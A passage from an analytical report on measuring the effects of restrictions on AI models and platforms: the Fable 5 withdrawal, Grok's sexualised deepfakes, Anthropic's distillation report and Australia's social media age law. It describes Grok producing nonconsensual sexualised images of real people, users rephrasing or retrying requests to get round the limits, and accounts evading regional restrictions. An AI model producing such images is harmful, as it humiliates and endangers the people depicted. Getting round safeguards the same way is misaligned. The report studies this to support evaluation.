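Tokens are a poor measure of work, too. *Quantitative Analysis* gives about 41,000 tokens per task for Opus 4.8 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5, apparently for comparable tasks. If a developer moves 100 such tasks from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5, Anthropic loses 4.1 million tokens and OpenAI gains 1.6 million. Total tokens fall by 61%, although the developer does as much work as before. Revenue gives a different ranking from tokens. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) put Anthropic at 12.3% of tokens in April but 46.3% of spending.

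Records of individual accounts would be far more useful, because a researcher could follow the accounts that used Fable 5 before the order. OpenRouter has licensed such records for research. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses them, but its data end in April 2026, before the withdrawal. OpenRouter's own usage study, *State of AI* (2026), appeared in January, so it doesn't cover the withdrawal either.

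### What Fable 5 users did on GitHub

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) is the best study of the withdrawal so far. It follows individual developers through their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line to a pull request naming the model it used. Hua compared 297 developers whose pull requests named Fable 5 in the few days before the order with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and whose pull requests never named Fable 5.

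Before the order, 82.3% of the first group's pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, its share rose to only 26.9%.

The 74.6% covers only pull requests that credit Claude. It leaves out work done with GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2, so it is not the share of Fable 5's users who switched to Opus 4.8. The share of these developers' pull requests that credited Claude fell from 16.5% to 6.7% during the suspension. It was at the same level before Fable 5's release, so many of the developers may have just stopped adding the credit.

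Hua measures the effect on work by the share of pull requests merged (accepted) within seven days. Using difference-in-differences, Hua estimates that this share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua then divides by 0.54, the average difference in use between the two situations, to estimate that using Fable 5 raised the share by 2.7 points (interval −2.6 to +8.0).

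A placebo test compared two periods without Fable 5, the weeks before its release and the suspension. The difference was −2.6 points, which could be due to chance but is larger than the effect the study was meant to measure.

The paper's title overstates its result. In the weeks before release, about 93% of these developers' pull requests were merged, so the rate could rise by at most about 7 percentage points. A rise of 4.3 points, the top of the confidence interval, would eliminate more than half of the unmerged pull requests. Also, in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who submitted them, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that a developer was satisfied with the work, but not how long it took or how good it was.

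Hua suggests that developers mostly give the newest model tasks that the older one could already do. If so, withdrawing the newest model does little harm to ordinary programmers as long as the second-best remains available. The developers' overall pace fits this explanation, since they opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. But this measure had no reliable comparison group, so it can't show how many they would have opened with Fable 5.

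Researchers could also look for substitution in the code of applications that call a model by name. *When the Model Retires* (2026) tried this for retired models. It found 5,139 code changes that seemed to replace a retired model, but only 62% were real replacements, and the rest included changes such as documentation updates. A search for projects that dropped Fable 5 would need similar manual checks. Companies announce retirements in advance, but Fable 5's users had only hours to prepare, so there may also be few such projects to find.

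### Estimating substitution from launches

Economists describe substitution with the diversion ratio, the share of people leaving one product who move to a particular alternative. In the study of adult websites, half of the time that users stopped spending on restricted sites went to unrestricted ones, a diversion ratio of 50%. AI models are rarely withdrawn, so researchers have tried to learn about diversion from more common events.

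*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used model launches to test whether new models take users from older ones. If they do, usage of the older model should drop as the new one spreads. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter clearly declined, while usage of rival companies' models showed no obvious change. When Google launched Gemini 2.0 Flash that month, usage did not decline for any of the comparison models. Fradkin concludes that the Claude launch mostly moved existing users and the Gemini launch expanded the market.

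This supports the idea that most Fable 5 users would move to another Anthropic model. But the method works only if nothing else important happens around the launch, and if the launch doesn't bring people to OpenRouter or drive them away. If 1,000 developers who had been using another Google model directly start using OpenRouter to try a new Gemini model, their usage looks like market expansion, although they have only changed models.

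Growth can also hide substitution. Suppose usage on OpenRouter grows by 20% in the month of a launch and a rival model stays at 10 billion tokens a day. Without the launch, the rival might have grown to 12 billion. In that case, the new model would have taken 2 billion tokens a day from the rival, but the usage chart would show no decline.

People choose whether to try a newly launched model, and those who do are probably the ones who find switching easiest, whereas a withdrawal forces all of a model's users to switch. Fradkin found that four popular apps each used a mix of models, which would make switching easy, but these apps aren't typical. Only 35.8% of applications in the account-level data of *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* used two or more models in the latest month.

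### Estimating substitution from prices

Users who leave a model when its price rises probably switch to the same models they would choose if it disappeared. The simplest way to model this switching, called logit, assumes that people who leave a product spread across the alternatives in proportion to each alternative's share. The calculation of how GLM-5.2's launch affected Anthropic's share used the same assumption. That assumption can be badly wrong if some products are much more alike than others.

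A nested logit model puts similar products into groups. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a thesis at New York University, used two groups, open and proprietary models, and 27 weeks of data ending in February 2026. In simplified form, the equation is

ln(*s* / *s*₀) = *α* ln(*p*) + *σ* ln(*w*) + other factors

where *s* is a product's share of the market, *s*₀ is the share of everything not sold on OpenRouter (the outside option), *p* is the price, and *w* is the product's share of its own group. *α* measures how strongly price affects demand. *σ* measures how closely products in the same group compete, from 0 (no more closely than with any other product) to nearly 1 (almost only with one another). Lisk estimates *σ* at 0.78.

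To see what this means for a withdrawal, suppose proprietary model A has 15% of the market, other proprietary models have 15%, open models have 20% and the outside option has 50%. If A disappears, its 15 points go to:

| Destination | Plain logit (*σ* = 0) | Nested logit (*σ* = 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| Other proprietary models | 2.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Open models | 3.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Outside option | 8.8 points | 2.2 points |

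Under Lisk's estimate, about four fifths of A's usage stays with proprietary models and only 6% moves to open ones. If this held in June 2026, few Fable 5 users would have moved to GLM-5.2. But open models accounted for only a quarter of the tokens in Lisk's data. They have since become more capable and much more popular on OpenRouter, so they may now be closer substitutes for proprietary models.

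The estimate also depends on several of Lisk's decisions. Individual models almost never change price, so Lisk combined each company's models into broad products such as "flagship" and "value" and used the average price. That average can change even when no model's price does. If a company sells one model at $10 and another at $2, and usage shifts from an even split to 80% on the cheaper one, the average falls from $6 to $3.60. Lisk tries to correct for this by predicting prices from the number and quality of competing models, which works only if these affect demand solely through price.

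Lisk also assumes that the outside option is half the market. At a third, the main result barely changes, but at two thirds *σ* rises above 1, which makes no sense in the model.

Estimates of how strongly price affects usage vary widely. *State of AI* compares different models and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. Lisk estimates about 8% for the same price difference. An earlier study by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimated slightly more than 10%, but *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, which used account-level data and stricter controls, found a small effect that was not statistically significant. Because the estimates differ so much for small price changes, it is risky to use them to predict what happens when a product disappears altogether.

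### Why these data say little about attackers

Attackers are too few to noticeably affect OpenRouter's totals. Suppose they account for one in every 10,000 tokens and all use Anthropic's models. If they all switched to GLM-5.2, Anthropic's share would fall by 0.01 percentage points, too little to detect beside a swing of 3.1 points.

Attackers may also choose different substitutes from other users. A programmer who loses Fable 5 will probably look for the next most capable model, and may also consider price. An attacker also has to consider which models refuse and which companies monitor their users. GLM-5.2 may therefore be a closer substitute for a jailbroken Fable 5 than Opus 4.8 is for an attacker, even if most programmers would choose Opus 4.8. OpenRouter's token counts don't include use by an attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it privately.

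## Counts of harmful output and reports of misuse

Usage records can show which models people turn to after a restriction, but not how much harm people do with them. Researchers can sometimes count the harm when it happens in public. In early January 2026, Grok's account on X, xAI's social media platform, publicly posted millions of images, many of them sexualised pictures of real people. Outsiders could therefore estimate how many there were and check what changed when xAI limited the tool.

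### The sequence of limits

X users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The company then introduced its limits in steps. The subscriber rule began on 8 January, or on 9 January according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. On 14 January, X announced the block on editing real people into revealing clothing, which also applied to paying subscribers (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). According to TechSpot, the UK was among the places where X blocked such images because they are illegal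 there.

Grok also has its own app and website, and accounts of the restrictions there differ. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, said in October that the company had in January also blocked images of real people in revealing clothing on the app and website. But Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not extend to either. Both accounts could be right if the company acted late in the month or only in Britain. Without the exact date, an evaluator can't tell whether a safeguard was in place when an image was made on the website in late January.

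### How many images Grok posted

The New York Times analysis used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The journalists used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 posts and another to judge which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

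The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images generated by Grok, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised. That proportion implies about three million sexualised images in the full set.

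Two other counts came out earlier. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics report on the subject, used an AI model to classify 20,000 images. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, analysed one day's output for Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Count | Dates of the images examined | What it counted | Share of images | Average per hour |
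|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% | about 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | about 11,400 |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | not given |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | not given | about 6,700 |

Chance explains little of the gap between 41% and 65%, because the margin of error on CCDH's figure is less than one percentage point for a random sample of 20,000. Differences in what each group counted explain far more. CCDH included men and children, and anyone in underwear or swimwear. It also did not look at the original photos or determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its count of three million would therefore include a picture that someone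 requested of themselves in a bikini.

Bouchaud's data suggest that such requests were a minority. Of the replies that mentioned Grok, 97.5% were to someone else's post. But this figure includes replies in which people only asked Grok a question, so it doesn't give the share of requested images that showed someone else.

The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter as much. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other images, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. Bouchaud manually checked the images that seemed to show minors and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000, but most of Bouchaud's sample predates the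 surge and the two counts use different definitions.

CIR's *Grok'd* analysed 1,625 requests for abusive images, 72% of which concerned women. The sample shows what the abuse was like but not how common it was, because the researchers collected only abusive requests.

### What changed after the limits

AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Its brief gives no sample size for the later figure.

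The share of images showing people in minimal attire doesn't reflect the full effect of the limits, because the subscriber rule also reduced the total number of images. Verified users accounted for 22% of Grok's images before that rule and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose Grok had been posting 100,000 images a day, 53,000 of them showing people in minimal attire. If verified users kept making the same number of images and everyone else stopped, the total would fall to 22,000. If 10% of those showed people in minimal attire, the daily number of such images would be 2,200. That is a fall of 96%, compared with a fall of 81% in the share, from 53% to 10%.

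The actual fall may have been smaller, since some people may have subscribed in order to continue. Conger and colleagues say the subscriber rule significantly reduced the number of images, but give no total for the days after it.

The drop is also hard to credit to the measure X announced on 14 January, because the share had already fallen by then. Collier, Goggin and colleagues (2026), in *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*, reviewed the account's replies on the morning of 9 January and found that it seemed to have largely stopped making sexualised images of identifiable people. X had probably begun blocking such requests before it said so. An evaluator who dated the restriction from 14 January would place most of the fall before it, and might conclude that the restriction did little.

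Some of the fall might have happened without the limits. Grok's output had jumped from about 35,000 images a day to about 490,000 within days of Musk's post, and such a sudden craze can fade quickly. Governments were also opening investigations, which may have put some users off. But a craze would be unlikely to end on the very day the subscriber rule began, so the limits probably caused much of the immediate drop. It is less certain that they explain the low numbers months later.

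### What repeat tests add

Nine Reuters reporters tested whether Grok would still produce sexualised or humiliating images of real people. They uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to alter them, often saying that the person had not consented. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts.

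Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate reflected a change to Grok or chance. If each prompt were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same few people wrote the prompts. The first round began on the day X announced the new block, so the tests did not measure the rate before the limits.

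Grok rejected the request as inappropriate in only seven of the 24 unsuccessful cases. In others, it gave no answer, returned an error or showed a different person. A user who gets an error can try again. If each attempt independently had a 67% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 96% of the time.

A single test shows even less. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Grok refused a request from Euronews on 20 January, but at the rate Reuters later found, one request in three would fail anyway. Grok also said it could no longer reliably produce such images, though a chatbot's account of its own safeguards is poor evidence of how they work.

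The compliance rate can stay high while the number of images collapses, because the number also depends on how many people ask:

harmful images = harmful requests × share of requests that succeed

Suppose users make 100,000 requests a day for harmful images and 82% succeed, producing 82,000 images. If requests fall to 5,000 and 67% succeed, the number of images falls by 96%, to 3,350, although the success rate has dropped by less than a fifth. A product that complies with only 1% of such requests will still produce 100,000 harmful images if it gets ten million of them.

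| | Repeat tests | Counts of posted images |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Whether the product complies with the tester's requests | How much harmful material appears in public |
| What the result depends on | The prompts, the account and the product version | The number of requests, the definition and what researchers can see |
| What they leave out | How often people make such requests | Private and deleted images |
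| Result for Grok | 82% of prompts in mid-January, 67% in late January | From around half of images to below 10% |

The results in the last row are consistent because X had made it much harder to get sexualised images through the public account, but the underlying product still made them for people who asked.

NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported in April that public examples seemed to have decreased significantly since January, but that a search of X still found dozens from the previous month. Users had found other ways to phrase their requests. That count is a minimum because the journalists said it was difficult to find them all. Most of the images were gone from X the day after xAI asked to review the findings, so a repeat search a week later would have found fewer even if Grok had made just as many.

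### Whether people moved elsewhere

Collier and colleagues found that on 9 January, the Grok app and the Grok tab on X still undressed people in photos without requiring a subscription. Ten days later, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity.

This shows that people were making such images there, but not that they had moved there because of the limits on X. On 7 January, before any of the limits, Wired and AI Forensics had already reported fully explicit images on Grok's website. To show that people moved, researchers would need comparable counts from before and after the limits. AI Forensics also doesn't explain in its brief how it chose the 2,000 conversations, so the same majority may not hold for all private use.

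AIGazine's *xAI Grok hits 314M visits in January 2026* reports that visits to the website rose 16%, from 271.1 million in December to 314 million in January. But these figures include visits for any purpose, January includes a week before the limits, and traffic had been growing every month. The publicity may also have attracted people who had no interest in making undressed images of people.

Other websites specialise in "nudifying" photos. The available figures come from different lists of sites:

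| Source | Period | Sites | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* | October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
| ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) | Published August 2026 | 181 | Over 40 million unique visitors a month |

The figures from ISD and Indicator don't show that traffic quadrupled after the limits on Grok, because ISD looked at 18 times as many sites and counted visitors, while Indicator counted visits. One person who visits a site five times is one visitor but five visits. Following the same ten sites every month would give a usable trend. Indicator had such a trend before the limits, a 4% rise over six months.

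Website traffic would still miss some substitutes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a board on the forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images of someone for free. One member might make images on a home computer for a hundred visitors. Some users also preferred to be less visible. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* quotes a complaint that so many public requests would ruin Grok's fakes for everyone and that people should make them in private groups.

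Oh, whose research was still in progress, told NBC News in April that Grok was still the largest generator of such images and probably produced more than all other nudifying tools combined. If she is right, it is unlikely that all of the lost output moved to other tools, but nobody has published an estimate of how much did.

A move to private use would also change the harm, even if the number of images stayed the same. An image posted under a woman's own photo humiliates her in front of her followers. She might never learn of a private image, or someone might later use it to blackmail her. Evaluators should count posted images to measure public harassment, and every image made to measure violations of consent.

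### What a provider's threat report can show

Companies that run AI services can see private conversations and account details that outsiders can't. They sometimes publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its model Claude to train their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It said they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. The Hacker News (2026) repeated these totals without confirming them. Anthropic competes with all three companies, which is a reason to want an outside check of its claims.

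The counts are at least consistent with one another. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 13 million for MiniMax, about 16.6 million in all. MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the total, so Anthropic would have reported only about 3.6 million exchanges if it had not detected MiniMax.

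If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, the report shows that its regional restriction didn't keep these companies out, and it gives a minimum for the scale of their use. It can't give a circumvention rate, because nobody knows how many accounts Anthropic missed or how many people in China tried and failed to get access. Nor does the number of accounts show how many people or organisations evaded the restriction, since three companies used 24,000 of them. These totals also exclude ordinary users, such as the scientists whose hidden use of ChatGPT showed up in their abstracts.

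The report also can't isolate the effect of the regional restriction. Training a rival model this way broke Anthropic's terms too, so the companies would have had reason to hide even if Claude had been on sale in China. The number of exchanges doesn't measure the harm, which depends on how much the rival models improved. A few thousand well-chosen answers might improve a model more than a million routine ones.

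### When the detection rate changes

The number of cases in a threat report depends on how much misuse there is and on how much of it the company finds:

cases reported = cases of misuse × detection rate

Suppose a service has 1,000 cases of misuse a month and finds 20% of them, so it reports 200. The company then introduces a restriction:

| What happens next | Actual cases | Detection rate | Cases reported |
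|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Misuse halves | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Monitoring gets worse | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Half of the misuse moves out of sight | 1,000 | 20% for half, 0% for the rest | 100 |
| Misuse falls and monitoring improves | 600 | 40% | 240 |

Reports halve in three of these cases, but misuse falls in only one. In the last row, reports rise by 20% although misuse falls by 40%. Misuse can therefore seem to be growing when a company starts monitoring more closely, or seem to be solved when it cuts its monitoring staff.

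An evaluator can correct for a known change in the detection rate by dividing the ratio of new to old reports by the ratio of new to old detection rates. In the last row, reports are 1.2 times their earlier level and the detection rate has doubled, so misuse is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6 times its earlier level.

Restricting Grok's image generation to subscribers may have reduced the number of harmful images, but it probably also made the remaining ones harder to detect. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child sexual abuse images, told NBC News that it couldn't search Grok beyond its pay barriers and didn't know what users were now generating. Victims are also less likely to complain about private images, because they may never find out about them.

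Outside researchers depend on the platform for access. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching such images. Figures on complaints are also hard to get. *Letter to X re Nudify Apps* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ossoff, asks X how many user reports it had received in the past year and what it had done about them. An answer would help, but the number of complaints also depends on how many victims know about the images and how easy it is to report them. News coverage in January may have led more people to complain about images that already existed.

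One remedy is to check a company's figures independently. After X reported how quickly it reviews complaints about suspected terrorist and hate content, Ofcom said it would compare the figures with its own tests. It also remained concerned about how effectively X takes down illegal posts, which faster reviews don't guarantee.

An auditor could estimate the detection rate for AI misuse by opening 50 test accounts that break a rule harmlessly and counting how many the company finds. If it finds 10, the detection rate is about 20%, and 200 reported cases suggest about 1,000 real ones. But real offenders probably hide better than the auditor's accounts, so the true number is probably higher.

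Another method estimates the total number of offending accounts by comparing two separate searches for the same misuse. Suppose a company's automated monitoring finds 200 offending accounts in a month, and outside investigators find 150, 60 of which the monitoring also found. The monitoring therefore found 40% of the investigators' accounts. If it also found 40% of all offending accounts, there were 200 / 0.4 = 500 in total. This works only if being found by one search doesn't make an account more likely to be found by the other. Careless offenders are easier for everyone to find, so the two lists will usually overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

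## Evaluations planned before a restriction begins

If an auditor first measures a company's detection rate after a restriction has begun, nobody can tell whether the restriction changed it. The GitHub studies of Italy's ban had a similar gap because they had no record of which developers used ChatGPT beforehand. Nobody had comparable counts of Grok's private images from before and after the limits on X, either. An evaluator who knows that a restriction is coming can collect such baseline data before it begins.

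Taking several baseline measurements instead of one shows the trend before the restriction, which helps to separate the restriction's effect from a change that was already under way. The evaluator should also ask how much people already use the tools they might switch to, because heavy use of an alternative after the restriction may have begun before it.

Planning also lets the evaluator choose outcomes before seeing any results. The fall in software releases during Italy's ban was the only significant result among 16. It would be much more convincing if the researchers had published an analysis plan beforehand that named releases as the main outcome. A good plan also specifies the comparison, the period, and how the researchers will treat people who drop out.

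When a restriction is announced in advance, people can adapt before it starts, so a baseline from the final week before the start may already include some of the restriction's effect.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia had a year to prepare for its minimum age for social media, which took effect on 10 December 2025. Evaluating this law involves many of the same problems as evaluating a restriction on an AI model, including false ages, workarounds and substitutes. Ten platforms, among them Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, must take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties, and children can still watch some content without an account.

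The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator that enforces the law, funds and leads the main evaluation. Its partners are Stanford University's Social Media Lab and a group of 11 academic advisers. The regulator has a stake in how well the law appears to work, but according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), it can't stop its academic partners from publishing.

In November and December 2025, researchers recruited 4,121 parent-child pairs for the evaluation, with children aged 10 to 16. They surveyed about a quarter of the pairs again after three months and plan to survey the whole group after six, 12 and 24 months. The questions cover accounts, workarounds, other apps, wellbeing and family life. Some families also agreed to let the researchers use school test results, health records or data from the child's phone.

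eSafety expects about half of the participants to drop out at each wave, which would leave 450 to 560 pairs for the last one. If a serious harm affected 2% of children, about ten children in that wave would report it. The phone data are thinner still. Of 3,036 families that could take part, 127 were still doing so in May 2026. The software also records the use of apps but not of websites, so a child who loses an Instagram account and watches in a browser instead would seem to have stopped.

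The evaluation's largest weakness is that it has no unaffected group of the same age, because the law covers the whole country. eSafety plans to compare children who follow the restrictions with children who don't. Those who follow them may have stricter parents or may already have cared less about social media. Researchers can use the baseline answers to match children on such differences, but only on the ones the survey asked about.

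eSafety has put the study's design and questionnaires online, and it promises to publish analysis plans as well. A plan protects against selective reporting only if it appears before the researchers see the data it covers.

A smaller study at the University of New South Wales also began before the law. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes baseline surveys of 375 pairs of parents and children aged 10 to 15. The researchers also ask the children for screenshots of their phones' screen-time reports. They call the design an interrupted time series, which normally means comparing the trend before an event with the trend after it. But each child has only one baseline survey and three later ones, so the study provides little evidence about the earlier trend.

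### The first three months

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 who took part in both of the first two surveys:

| Share of children who | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had and used an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
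| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |

Accounts fell more than twice as much as use. About 13% of the children had lost or given up all their accounts on restricted platforms, but most of these children still used at least one of those platforms. Only 3% of all the children had given up their accounts and stopped using the platforms altogether.

The survey also asked why children still had accounts. Of those who did, 50.2% said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had an account that listed their age as 16 or over, and 7.4% had used a VPN. Much of the continued use therefore happened because platforms had not yet enforced the rule, not because children evaded it, so the results provide little evidence about what effect the law would have if platforms enforced it.

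Enforcement has since become stricter. HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts* reports that Meta made half of its first-year account removals after July, and that parliament doubled the maximum fine. The 12-month survey will therefore measure the effect of a stricter restriction than the three-month survey did. Meta's count starts on 4 December, six days before the law took effect, so some children may have lost accounts before they answered the baseline survey.

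The children were also about four months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts. If another 2% of the children would have opened accounts in that time without the law, the law reduced account-holding by about 12 percentage points instead of 10.

Girls messaged more often without using social media any less, so the growth in messaging may not be substitution. eSafety cautions that changes in the platforms children use may be ordinary fluctuations. A survey of parents alone would probably have shown a much larger fall in use than the children reported, because the share of parents who didn't know that their child used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

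Data from existing customers can be misleading too. Thorbecke's *Banning kids from social media is only half a solution* cites a parental-control company that found that TikTok use rose among children aged 10 to 12 after the ban. The company's figures cover only families that already used its software to restrict apps.

In the survey, children reported using AI chatbots, assistants and companions about as often as before. Their answers could help to evaluate Australia's later age checks for AI companion chatbots. But the survey covers all three in one question, so the answers might not change if children gave up companions and used assistants more for homework. The evaluation's stated objectives concern only the social media law.

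### Comparing people on either side of a limit

A regression discontinuity design can estimate the effect of a law with an age limit by comparing people just above and just below the limit. If the limit is 16, a person who turned 16 last week is much like one who will turn 16 next week, but the law applies to only one of them. Researchers plot an outcome against age, fit a line on each side of the limit and measure the gap between the lines at the limit.

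Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, recruited 436 people aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and surveyed 408 of them again after three months. They found no clear gap at age 16 in daily social media use or time spent on it. The University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) presents this as evidence of a small effect, but the study could have missed a fairly large one. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference between 90% and 45% in daily use. Their calculation also assumed 450 participants aged 14 to 17, but the study included 12- and 13-year-olds, whose data reveal little about what happens at 16.

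Other figures in the same survey suggest a larger effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. A difference-in-differences estimate would be a fall of 18 percentage points. However, the groups are small, and the researchers had expected no change in the older group. They had planned to look for a gap at the age limit, so the 18-point estimate is a reason for further study rather than a finding.

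Several things can go wrong with this design:

- People on the "unrestricted" side may have been restricted until recently. Someone who turned 16 in February 2026 may have lost an account in December and not yet opened another.
- Friends affect each other. If 15-year-olds leave a platform, their 16-year-old friends have less reason to use it, and the gap shrinks even though the law has reduced use in both groups.
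- False ages hide the gap if children just under the limit keep their accounts by lying. They do more damage if the researcher takes ages from the platform, because the children who lied then appear on the wrong side of the limit.

Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, introduced a limit for under-18s in 2025 that could be studied this way. Ages that users gave before the company announced the limit would be more useful than ages they gave afterwards, when 17-year-olds had a new reason to claim to be 18. A sudden excess of users who say they have just turned 18 would suggest that some are misreporting their age.

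Much else changes at 18, including schooling and access to other adult services, and baseline data can help separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the limit. Suppose that before the limit, people just over 18 were 4 percentage points more likely than people just under 18 to talk to an AI companion every day, and that afterwards the gap is 10 points. If nothing else about turning 18 has changed, the limit accounts for 6 of the 10 points. This estimate would apply to people close to 18, and the effect on 13-year-olds might be quite different.

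The design also works for vetted access if the company scores applicants. If it admits everyone with at least 70 points, researchers can compare those who scored 69 with those who scored 70. The comparison fails if reviewers add a point or two for applicants they want to admit.

### Starting at different times in different places

A government or company can introduce a rule in a few places at a time and compare them with the places still waiting. It is best to choose the order at random, because if the places with the worst problems go first, their incidents might have fallen anyway as an unusually bad period ended.

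Countries sometimes stagger their restrictions by accident. The Conversation's *Is Australia's social media ban for under 16s working?* (2026) reports that the UK plans its own ban for 2027, so British children could serve as a comparison for Australian ones until then. This would require someone to have asked both groups the same questions since 2025. Australia's last survey is due at the end of 2027, when British children may also be under a ban. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban* reports that France had also planned a ban, for children under 15, but its top court blocked it.

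The design assumes that a rule in one place doesn't affect the others. Suppose two regions each have 10 incidents a month, and a rule in region A leads some offenders to operate in region B instead. Incidents fall to 7 in A and rise to 12 in B. Comparing the changes in the two regions would give an estimate of 5 incidents prevented a month, although the total fell by only 1.

Cyberattacks are especially hard to study by introducing a restriction in some regions before others, because an attacker who loses access in one region may have been attacking companies in another. The restriction then also prevents attacks in regions that don't have it yet, so comparing regions underestimates its effect. A staged introduction is better suited to harms that fall on the users themselves, such as heavy dependence on a companion chatbot. Some users will still get around the restriction with a VPN, so researchers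 would need to record where people live as well as where they seem to connect from.

When a restriction starts in different regions at different times, people in the regions still waiting may prepare for it, for instance by downloading an open-weight model. The evaluation would then compare people under the restriction with people who have already changed their behaviour. Keeping the order of regions secret until shortly before each start reduces this problem, but it gives legitimate users less time to prepare.

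### Admitting approved users in random order

A company that opens a restricted model to vetted users often can't admit them all at once. If it has approved 400 security teams and has room for 200, it can choose the first 200 by lottery and admit the rest three months later. Until then, the waiting teams show what the admitted teams would have done without the model. OpenAI could do this as it widens defenders' access to Astra's cyber capabilities.

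A team that knows it will soon have the model may put off hard jobs until then, which would make the model's effect look larger than it is. Suppose the admitted teams each fix 12 vulnerabilities in those three months and the waiting teams each fix 9, but would have fixed 10 if they hadn't been expecting the model. Comparing the two groups suggests that the model adds 3 fixes per team, when it really adds 2.

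Evasion and spillovers push the estimate the other way. A waiting team may borrow an admitted team's account, or benefit when an admitted team repairs software that both use. The order is also no longer random if the company moves its largest customers to the front. Researchers should therefore record the original lottery order and compare teams by when that order scheduled them to be admitted.

Such a lottery measures what approved defenders gain from access, and therefore what they lose by waiting for it. It can't measure the harm that vetting prevents, because a company won't admit suspected attackers at random.

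### How long it takes to count a rare harm

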